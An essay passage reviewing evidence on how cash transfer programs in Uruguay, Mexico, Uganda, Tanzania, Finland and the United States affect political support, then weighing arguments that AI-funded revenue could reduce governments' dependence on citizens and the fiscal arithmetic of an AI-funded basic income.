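Feeling obliged to a charity has few political consequences, but people who feel obliged to a government can repay it with their votes. The strongest sign that they might comes from Uruguay. A left-wing coalition, the Frente Amplio, took power there for the first time in March 2005, after a severe economic crisis. The next month it launched a temporary program called PANES. Just over 102,000 households, nearly a tenth of the country's total, received about $70 a month, more than half of what the average applicant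 household said it earned. Most also got a card for buying food.

Officials predicted each applicant's income from facts such as schooling and housing, and paid those below a cutoff. Applicants could not tailor their answers to the formula, because researchers wrote it months after the interviews. Researchers could therefore compare households on either side of the cutoff, as others had compared Brazilian towns near the population thresholds.

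*Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2009) compared 1,942 households near the cutoff about eighteen months into the program. Respondents rated the current government as better than the previous one, the same or worse. Support for the current government was about 91 percent among eligible households and 77 percent among the rest. The estimated effect was 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the method, or 11 to 13 in the version published in 2011. Most of the change came from people who would otherwise have rated the two governments the same.

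PANES formally required recipients to send their children to school and to health checkups. The government never enforced these rules, so the payments were unconditional in practice, although 56 percent of recipient households knew of at least one condition.

PANES ended in December 2007. Two or three months later, former recipients were still 8 to 12 points more supportive, even though a replacement program was paying cash to both groups at equal rates. This suggests that people weren't simply offering support in exchange for the next payment. But many former recipients still had their food cards, while newcomers to the replacement program were waiting for theirs, so part of the gap may reflect a benefit that only one group was getting.

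Gratitude would explain the lasting support, but so would learning. Voters had never seen the Frente Amplio govern and could not be sure whom it would favor. Suppose a poor household thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the new government cares about people like them. A government that cares would pay such a household with a probability of 80 percent, and one that doesn't would pay with a probability of 20 percent. Once the money arrives, the household should put the chance that the government cares at

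(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, or 80 percent.

A household that applied and got nothing should lower its estimate to 20 percent. Neither that household nor one that received payments has a reason to change its estimate when the program ends. A voter who reasons this way is predicting which party will help in the future, not acting out of obligation to the government. Manacorda and colleagues found that such a model could fit their results, but they could not rule out gratitude and think both probably mattered.

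Everyone in the study had applied, so some of the gap may come from disappointment among those the government turned down. A universal payment would have no rejected applicants.

Uruguay held no national election during the study, so nobody knows how many votes PANES won. The closest evidence is that the program raised confidence in the president by 9 points, and that in other surveys Uruguayans who trusted the president were much more likely to say they would vote for the Frente Amplio.

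### A mistaken map in Mexico

Mexico's Progresa program seemed to provide the missing evidence on votes. It paid poor families if they met requirements such as sending their children to school. For an evaluation, it enrolled 320 villages about two years before another 186, which joined shortly before the presidential election of July 2000. The political scientist Ana De La O reported in 2013 that early enrollment had increased turnout by 7 percent and the ruling party's vote share by 9 percent, but had not affected support for opposition parties.

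*Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* (Imai, King and Velasco Rivera, 2020) reanalyzed the election and found no effect on support for the ruling party. The disagreement is over how to match villages to election precincts. The census recorded villages, but the election results covered precincts, which may contain several villages each. De La O had matched the two sets of records by village name, but census and election officials had chosen the names separately, so the same name could refer to two different places.

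One precinct in the state of San Luis Potosí had six villages with a total of 97 inhabitants, but the matching by name had assigned it Ciudad Valles, a city of more than 100,000. Imai and colleagues located each village by its map coordinates and found that the original data gave the wrong population for 71.3 percent of the precincts. Such errors can badly distort any rate calculated by dividing votes by population. With the corrected data, early enrollment had no statistically significant effect on turnout or on support for the ruling party.

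Imai and colleagues found the same in their own large experiment, which tested whether a public health insurance program in Mexico affected the 2006 presidential election. They argue that voters have no reason to reward a ruling party for a program if the party cannot choose who benefits and all the main parties voted for the program.

The correction of the Progresa data is convincing, but all the villages had joined the program by election day, so the comparison shows only that an extra two years in it won the ruling party no detectable extra support. If families were as grateful after a few months as after two years, the comparison would miss any effect of that gratitude on votes. Precinct results also include the votes of neighbors who got no money, so they understate any effect on recipients.

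Uruguay's result could still be right, because the Frente Amplio created PANES as soon as it took office and publicized it heavily, giving recipients good reason to connect the money with one party. A dividend that paid everyone by formula, with the support of both main parties, would be more like the Mexican programs.

### Who gets the credit

Voters can credit a government for a benefit only if they can see that it is responsible. *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* (2024) compares two American job programs of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration (WPA) put unemployed people directly on the federal payroll, while the Public Works Administration (PWA) subsidized jobs at private firms. Support for the Democrats, who had created both programs, rose where the WPA was active, but the PWA had no discernible effect on voting. Both programs paid people to work, so they are weak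 evidence about unconditional money, but the comparison suggests that politicians would get less credit for a dividend paid through a company.

Benefits can also turn people against the party that created them. In *Dissecting Racial Politicization*, Avenancio Leon, Howard and Mullins (2026) found that exposure to Food Stamps, the American program that helps poor households buy food, made Black voters more likely to register and vote as Democrats and white voters more likely to be Republicans. These differences lasted at least half a century, and changing racial attitudes did not explain them. The researchers suggest that parties can gain by deliberately shaping how voters see a policy, and they find signs of this in congressional speeches and voting from the years when the program was spreading across the country.

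The two groups moved apart, whereas both should have moved toward the party that delivered the help if perceived obligation were the main force. Apparently they had learned to see the same program differently. Early arguments over an AI dividend, such as whether it is a citizen's share or a handout, could therefore affect voting long after most people have forgotten who passed the law.

### Support for the opposition in Uganda

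In Uganda, a government grant seems to have helped the government's opponents. In 2006, officials invited young adults in the poor north to form groups and propose how they would use a cash grant to learn and practice a trade, such as carpentry or tailoring. In 2008, they chose 265 of 535 eligible groups by lottery. The grants averaged $382 per person, about a year's income. Four years later, recipients were earning 38 percent more than members of groups that had lost the lottery.

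Yoweri Museveni had been president since 1986, and his party used patronage to stay in power. A majority of people credited the government with the program, so he had reason to expect thanks. *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2017) reports what both groups said about the 2011 election. In the group without grants, 88 percent said they had voted for Museveni, and the share among recipients was 4 points lower. About 4 percent of people without grants had joined an opposition party or worked to get one elected, and recipients were almost twice as likely to have done so.

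Blattman and colleagues suggest that the money made people independent. A poor person who relies on favors from the ruling party can't risk opposing it openly. Suppose someone earns $1 a day and gets favors worth another 30 cents, which would stop if they campaigned for the opposition. Campaigning would cost them 23 percent of their income. If a grant helps them earn $1.38 a day from a trade, losing the same favors would cost them only 18 percent.

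Several findings fit this explanation. Recipients had nearly the same opinions of the parties as non-recipients but differed in their votes and public activities, as one would expect if the money had freed them to act on views they already held. People who earned more were more likely to support the opposition publicly. Recipients were also slightly less likely to report that party workers had mobilized them to vote.

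This evidence is not conclusive. Higher earners may differ from others in ambition or education, which could also affect their politics. Some recipients may have thanked foreign donors, since the World Bank helped fund the program. Working in groups may have made people more politically active. Blattman and colleagues also did not plan to study politics when they designed the trial, so the differences might be due to chance. They were more cautious in the published version, *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (2018), which describes only a slight increase in campaigning and voting for the opposition.

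The explanation also depends on the form of the payment. The Ugandan grants came once, and nobody could take back the skills and tools people had bought with them. Suppose the person in the example had stayed at $1 a day and the government had paid them 38 cents a day instead of a grant. Their total income would still be $1.68. But if officials could stop both the payment and the favors, the person would risk losing 68 cents, or about 40 percent of that income, by opposing them. A regular payment makes people more independent only if officials can't withhold it from their critics.

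### Trust in Tanzania

Votes are a crude measure of how people feel about those in power. *Cash Transfers Increase Trust in Local Government* (Evans, Holtemeyer and Kosec, 2018) reports on a trial in Tanzania that measured trust. The government randomly assigned 40 villages to begin receiving cash in 2010 and another 40 to wait about two and a half years. Committees elected by the villagers chose recipients for their poverty, and on average 23 percent of households in a village got money. The payments came to about 13 percent of household spending, and families had to send their children to school and visit a clinic.

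Trust in elected local leaders rose substantially, but trust in appointed officials did not. People also came to see their leaders as more honest and responsive. Since the waiting villages had elected committees too, the elections alone can't explain the difference.

People's views of their leaders improved most in villages that had held at least four public meetings in the year before the program. At such meetings, residents hear how leaders have used money and can complain. This suggests that the added trust rested partly on information, although villages that hold more meetings may also be better run. People who trust their leaders may also check on them less, which might please a government that wanted obedient citizens.

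Families had to use school and health services to keep their payments, and records from the school and health committees became easier to obtain in the villages with payments. Records from finance committees did not, so closer attention to the program apparently didn't spread to the rest of the village budget. People said they were more willing to take part in community projects, but they did not take part more often and were no more likely to vote.

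### Turnout in Finland and the United States

In 2017 and 2018, Finland ran the first nationwide basic income experiment to be set up by law and to choose participants by lottery. It paid unemployed people an unconditional income, and those chosen could not opt out. Hirvonen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, matched participants to official records and found that the basic income raised turnout in municipal elections by about 3 percentage points. Among people on the margin of voting, turnout rose by 6 to 8 points. The effect persisted in national elections after the payments ended.

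The payment of €560 a month was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit, so the main change for many recipients was how the state treated them. They no longer had to prove that they were looking for work, and they could keep the money if they found a job. Hirvonen and colleagues think this made people trust political institutions more and feel more able to influence them. The Nomad Today reported that the final government evaluation also found that recipients had more trust in other people and in institutions.

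According to *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, the government tightened job-search requirements during the trial, but only for the control group. Some of the later difference in voting between the groups may therefore reflect unemployed people in the control group feeling harassed, rather than recipients feeling trusted. Even if so, the conditions a state attaches to its payments affect whether people vote.

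The American trial involved much more money. Nonprofit organizations gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effect on political participation or engagement. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, and many scholars have assumed this is because money gives people the time and resources for politics. If so, the payments should have raised turnout by a predictable amount, but the researchers could rule out an increase that large.

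Recipients' political preferences also stayed largely the same, with no marked shift for or against bigger government. Higher-income Americans tend to be more conservative on economic issues, but the payments did not move recipients in that direction as much as that pattern would predict.

Finland and the United States differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but who made the payments may explain much of the contrast. The Finnish payment changed people's dealings with the state. As OpenResearch's *Key Findings* points out, the American money did not come from the government, so recipients had no new reason to thank the government, trust it or learn about it. The American result is still relevant to the fear that comfortable recipients will lose interest in public life, because three years of substantial unconditional income did not make these people withdraw from politics.

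### From a trial to a permanent payment

A permanent universal dividend would differ from every one of these programs.

| Program | Who paid | Who received it | How long | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveDirectly in Homa Bay | Foreign donors, through a charity | Poor households | One grant | None |
| PANES in Uruguay | The government | Poor households below a cutoff | Under three years | Some, not enforced |
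| Progresa in Mexico | The government | Poor families | Ongoing | School and health |
| Youth grants in Uganda | The government, with a World Bank loan | Groups of young adults | One grant | An approved business plan |
| Village transfers in Tanzania | A government agency | The poorest households in each village | Ongoing from 2010 | School and clinic visits |
| Finland's basic income | The government | Unemployed people | Two years | None |
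| The OpenResearch trial | Nonprofits | Low-income adults | Three years | None |

When payments are targeted, recipients may feel lucky, chosen or ashamed, and neighbors who get nothing may feel cheated. If everyone gets the same amount, nobody is singled out, so gratitude and stigma should both be weaker. People might also stop fearing a hidden catch sooner, because they could see that the payments had not harmed their neighbors. But paying everyone would not satisfy the man in Homa Bay who thought it wrong to take anything for free.

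Uruguayans learned something about an untested government from its new program, but voters would learn nothing about current politicians from a permanent dividend that had arrived every year for two decades. To win credit, politicians would have to promise an increase, as Mongolia's parties did, or defend the payment against a cut. People would also come to rely on the money more than participants in a three-year trial safely can. The trials therefore can't show how recipients would act if they feared losing an income they had built their lives around.

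Like comparisons of earlier and later arrivals in Alaska, trials that compare individuals miss any effect that reaches everyone. If a national dividend led parties to campaign on its size and newspapers to report on the fund, such a trial would show no difference.

The trials also didn't change how governments were funded. Uruguay's government paid for PANES, which cost 0.41 percent of GDP a year, out of its ordinary revenue. The American donors spent about $36 million on their 1,000 recipients over three years. Paying every American at the same rate would cost about $4.1 trillion a year. None of the participants' governments had found a new source of income on that scale, or stopped needing their taxes because of it.

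## The argument that AI revenue would free governments from their citizens

The American government depends on workers for revenue. Taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of it in 2024, according to Dorrell in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* If AI did most of the work, the government would need another source of money, most obviously the companies that own the AI. Several writers fear that it would then have little reason to listen to its citizens or even to support them. If they are right, people could begin to receive a basic income funded by AI just as they lost the power to stop the government from withdrawing it.

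### Why states and companies invest in people

Drago and Laine (2025) make the best-known version of this argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think states and large companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, by paying taxes or doing profitable work, and they can threaten those in power, by voting them out or revolting.

Financial incentives explain a good deal of what rich states do. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $15,000 and raises a pupil's later earnings by $3,000 a year for 40 years. If the state takes a quarter of the extra earnings in tax, it eventually collects $30,000. If AI could do the graduate's job for less, the state would collect none of that. The schooling might be just as good for the pupil, but it would no longer pay for itself. Companies would change in a similar way, since they offer software engineers high salaries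 and free meals only because they need their work.

Drago and Laine therefore expect governments to spend less on schools and social programs and more on whatever helps AI companies grow. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for them. A country that taxed AI companies heavily to fund a basic income might also fall behind rivals that didn't.

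Citizens could still pressure their government by voting or revolting. Drago and Laine accept Eibl and Hertog's finding that some rulers of oil states built welfare states when mass movements threatened them. But they think rulers could return to repression once the danger had passed, and that AI would make revolts much harder. Surveillance could identify the organizers early, and cheap drones could defeat an armed uprising. They expect autocracies that replace labor with AI to neglect their people, and think a country probably has to be a democracy to avoid this.

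They accept that incentives don't always win, because cultures and institutions change slowly. They base their long-run argument on competition between states, which they illustrate with ancient weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron let rulers arm a large part of the population, and economic inequality fell. An army of machines could make ordinary people as irrelevant to war as they were in the Bronze Age.

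### Soldiers who can refuse and companies that can bargain

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states also need people to carry out their orders. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and judges and clerks use discretion when they apply the law. Soldiers may stop being loyal to a ruler who badly mistreats the population because their own families belong to it, a reason AI systems would not have.

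This change could happen without any politician planning it. Replacing officials with AI might reduce corruption and improve services, so each step could be popular. Elections could continue while legislators relied on AI to draft and interpret laws that citizens could no longer understand. Kulveit and colleagues think people might even be well off, with a basic income or shares of their own, while losing influence over how the economy and the state are run. Companies that profited from automation could use the money to lobby for more of it, which would make it harder for voters to stop.

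*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. But mass unemployment could provoke a political reaction while governments still need human soldiers and officials, and voters might restrict AI before they lose the means to do so.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is more worried about who would control the government. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he describes what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help, so the government would have to strike a deal with AI companies to collect more from them. In return, the companies would gain a say in how it spent the money. Ordinary taxpayers may once have gained a voice through the same kind of bargaining, but this time the government would be bargaining with a handful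 of companies. They could also threaten to withhold their AI from a country, and doing so would have the effect of a general strike.

Carvalho adds that some wealthy owners might have little left to tax. He imagines a family that owns a car factory. When the family sells cars and hires cooks and cleaners, the government can tax the profits, the wages and the family's purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house, there are no profits, wages or purchases to tax. The government could still tax the family's land or factory, but it would have to value them without any sales to go by.

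Carvalho also thinks that elites would have less to fear from unrest. European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes stopped production, but robots don't strike. He cites research on Chinese local governments, which bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and reduced unrest by using it. He concludes that elites would have no incentive to provide a basic income.

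Part of this argument depends on a few companies controlling the best AI. If anyone could run a powerful system cheaply, companies couldn't threaten a country by withholding theirs. But employers would need workers even less, and competition would leave less AI rent to fund payments to those workers.

### Supporting people who don't work

Trammell and Ho suggest that this outlook may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor earns little, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. Transfers to everyone could continue indefinitely in the same way. Each rich person would pay taxes because the others' taxes funded a legal system that punished anyone who didn't pay, so nobody could gain by refusing alone as long as the rest kept paying.

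The elderly are weaker evidence than they seem that states will support people who pay little tax, because they vote, most of them used to work, and today's workers expect to be old one day. People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better example, because many of them will never pay much tax and states support them anyway. But they are a minority, and a working majority pays for their support. Qatar's citizens come closer to the situation that Drago and Laine fear, since foreigners do most of the work and the state supports the citizens generously. That arrangement has lasted for decades, though the citizens have little control over it.

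Trammell and Ho also explain why people might want a stronger guarantee. By the same reasoning, the public could live on charity forever, with all robot owners giving money away each year because any who stopped would lose the others' cooperation. Nobody proposes to rely on this, since a crisis or a new agreement among the owners could end it. Laws and elections support a basic income, but it still depends on the owners continuing to obey the state.

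Ownership could make the income more secure. If an AI company moved abroad, the government might lose the power to tax it, but shareholders, including a sovereign wealth fund, would still receive their dividends and keep their votes. But a share is a legal right that a government can change. Mongolia's government repeatedly took back citizens' mining shares in exchange for other benefits. Only Trammell and Ho's kill switches would work without legal protection, and Trammell and Ho admit that the risk would be immense.

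People could use a cash payment to buy shares themselves, so it isn't obvious that the state should give them shares instead. Trammell and Ho's most relevant reason for giving shares is that widespread ownership may protect everybody. If millions of small shareholders keep a few owners from dominating a country, someone who has sold all their shares is protected too. Each person therefore has too little reason to keep their shares, even if widespread ownership would make everyone safer.

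### How far AI resembles oil

Drago and Laine cite oil states as evidence of what happens when governments don't need their people's taxes, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) stretch this evidence too far in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman "live in abject poverty", which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The phrase "abject poverty" does appear in a passage from Eibl and Hertog that *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, but it describes Equatorial Guinea, and the passage presents Oman as a success. Omanis got schools and clinics but little say in government, so their history is better evidence for a fear of losing power than for a fear of destitution.

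Drago and Laine also count Norway as a rentier state, though by their own figure it gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, below the 40 percent that Luciani required. Some of the other differences between oil and AI strengthen their argument, and others weaken it.

Oil runs out, which gives a government a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. Drago and Laine argue that AI won't run out, so governments would lose this reason. But AI revenue can end in other ways. A model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better or cheaper one, and competition can eliminate the rent even while the technology keeps improving. A sensible government would save some of the money, as Norway does with its oil revenue. It would have a reason to train workers only if their work could replace the lost revenue.

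Oil revenue also rises and falls with the price of oil, and taxes on profits can be just as unstable. American corporate income tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24 percent, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Total receipts still grew, mainly because people paid more in income and payroll taxes. A government that relied on AI profits would not have those taxes to offset a loss. After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Gulf governments began planning taxes on their citizens' spending, and a fall in AI profits could similarly show a government that it needs taxpayers.

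Unlike an oil field, an AI company's profits can be moved to a tax haven, by giving a subsidiary there the rights to the company's software and having its other subsidiaries pay to use it. This limits what governments can collect and makes them more anxious to please the companies. Oil-producing states took most of the profits of foreign oil companies in the 1970s, but a small country that uses American AI has nothing comparable to seize. The results of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* depend heavily on how much of the AI software foreigners own. Irwin and colleagues would tax AI where people use it, so that companies could not avoid the tax by moving their profits.

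AI could be much worse than oil because it could remove rulers' need for workers and soldiers. Oil "requires little labor, and much of it from foreigners", as a historian quoted in the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* put it, but oil rulers still need people in their armies, police forces and ministries. Some have tried to depend less on citizens they don't trust. Bahrain, for example, kept many Shi'a out of its security forces and brought in foreign troops in 2011. With machines, a ruler could need the loyalty only of the people who control the machines. No oil state has reached that point, so the history of oil can't show what would happen next.

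The main reason for optimism is that the countries leading in AI include some with established democratic institutions, whereas many oil states were dictatorships before they became rich. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided this. This fits the evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power without usually destroying established democracies. However, those democracies still needed their people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Norway's elections have survived oil wealth, but that doesn't show they would survive if the state needed none of these things.

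Oil states sell most of their oil to foreigners, so they don't need customers at home. AI companies do sell to people in their own countries, and those people need money to spend, but this gives the companies only a weak reason to support a basic income. Suppose a company pays $100 in tax to fund payments, and the recipients spend $10 of it on the company's products. If half of that is profit, the company gets back $5 of its $100. Drago and Laine also think that companies and governments could increasingly sell to one another, leaving ordinary consumers out. A government that taxed people's AI purchases would have the same problem as the company, since it would recover only a small part of the money it had paid out.

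### How much of the federal budget AI could supply

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They think the curse will have taken hold once states depend on companies as much as oil states depend on oil. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average revenue of OECD countries in 2022. In the United States, corporate income taxes supplied only 6.5 percent of federal receipts in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

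The Sanders fund alone would provide only a small share of federal revenue. Federal receipts were $5,235 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Combined Statement of Receipts, Outlays, and Balances of the United States Government* (2025). If the fund added $350 billion a year to those receipts, it would provide about 6 percent of the total. That would cover less than a fifth of the fiscal 2026 deficit, which was $1.99 trillion according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). To reach Luciani's 40 percent without any fall in other taxes, AI would have to bring in about $3.5 trillion a year. At a 5 percent payout, this would take a fund of about $70 trillion, ten times the size of the one Sanders proposed.

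The result is different if taxes on work disappear. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that income and payroll taxes withheld at source, mostly from wages, made up 67 percent of receipts in the first seven months of the fiscal year. At that share, about $3,500 billion of 2025 receipts came from labor. The table shows the effect of losing nine-tenths of this revenue with everything else unchanged.

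| Case | Taxes on labor, in billions | Other revenue, in billions | New AI revenue, in billions | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's taxes plus the Sanders fund | $3,500 | $1,735 | $350 | 6% |
| Most labor taxes gone, Sanders fund only | $350 | $1,735 | $350 | 14% |
| Most labor taxes gone, AI revenue replaces them | $350 | $1,735 | $3,150 | 60% |

With only the Sanders fund, the government would lose more than half its revenue and would urgently need other taxes. It would pass Luciani's threshold once AI brought in about $1,390 billion a year, slightly less than half the lost labor taxes. Even then, the comparison with oil states would be inexact, because Luciani counted rents from abroad and much of the AI money would come from sales at home.

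The argument also depends on whether the government keeps the money. If Congress sent the whole $350 billion to citizens, none of it would pay for courts or the army, so the government would need its taxpayers as much as before. The danger Drago and Laine describe comes from AI revenue that the government can spend on itself.

### What AI would have to earn to fund a basic income

A payment large enough to live on would take far more money than the Sanders fund could provide. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, considers paying every American adult $12,000 a year, which would cost about $3.1 trillion, or 11 percent of GDP. Nayebi calculates that the income from AI could fund this without new taxes once AI was five to six times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks machines can do. AI would reach that level around 2031 if its productivity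 doubled every two years from 2025, or around 2052 if doubling took ten years.

Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42 percent of all tasks and that AI creates no new jobs. The remaining tasks are still essential, so they limit how much the economy can gain from better machines. People save 22 percent of output, and 5.6 percent of the capital stock wears out each year. The government takes 14.5 percent of AI income, roughly the effective rate of federal corporate tax. Nayebi also estimates that running costs use up about 60 percent of that income. The government's revenue from AI, as a share of GDP, is then

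Θ(1 − c)R

where Θ is the share that the government takes, c is the share that goes to costs, and R is the income from AI capital as a share of GDP.

These figures can't produce the result. Multiplying 0.145 by 0.4 gives 0.058, so even if AI capital earned all the income in the country, the government would receive at most 5.8 percent of GDP, about half the cost of the payment. For the government to raise $3.1 trillion, AI would have to earn about $53 trillion a year in an economy of $29 trillion. Nayebi's threshold comes from a formula that allows R to exceed 1, but AI can't earn more than the whole national income.

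The plan becomes possible if the government takes a larger share. If it took a third and costs stayed the same, AI would have to earn about $23 trillion, or 79 percent of GDP. Growth would also help. If AI doubled the size of the economy, $12,000 per adult would cost only about 5 percent of GDP, which the current tax rate could just cover.

Nayebi uses "rent" for everything that AI capital earns, including the normal return that investors need, so the AI rent that a government could safely tax would be smaller. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* uses a deliberately conservative estimate of rent, about an eighth of output. An eighth of American output would be about $3.7 trillion, so the basic income would use up roughly 85 percent of the rent before the government paid for anything else.

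The source of the money might also weaken the public's control over it. In Nayebi's model, a monopoly makes a basic income easier to fund because it earns higher profits that the government can share. But a monopoly would also give one company the bargaining power that Carvalho fears. If the government broke up the monopoly to protect itself, the profits that fund the basic income would fall, so recipients might oppose the breakup.
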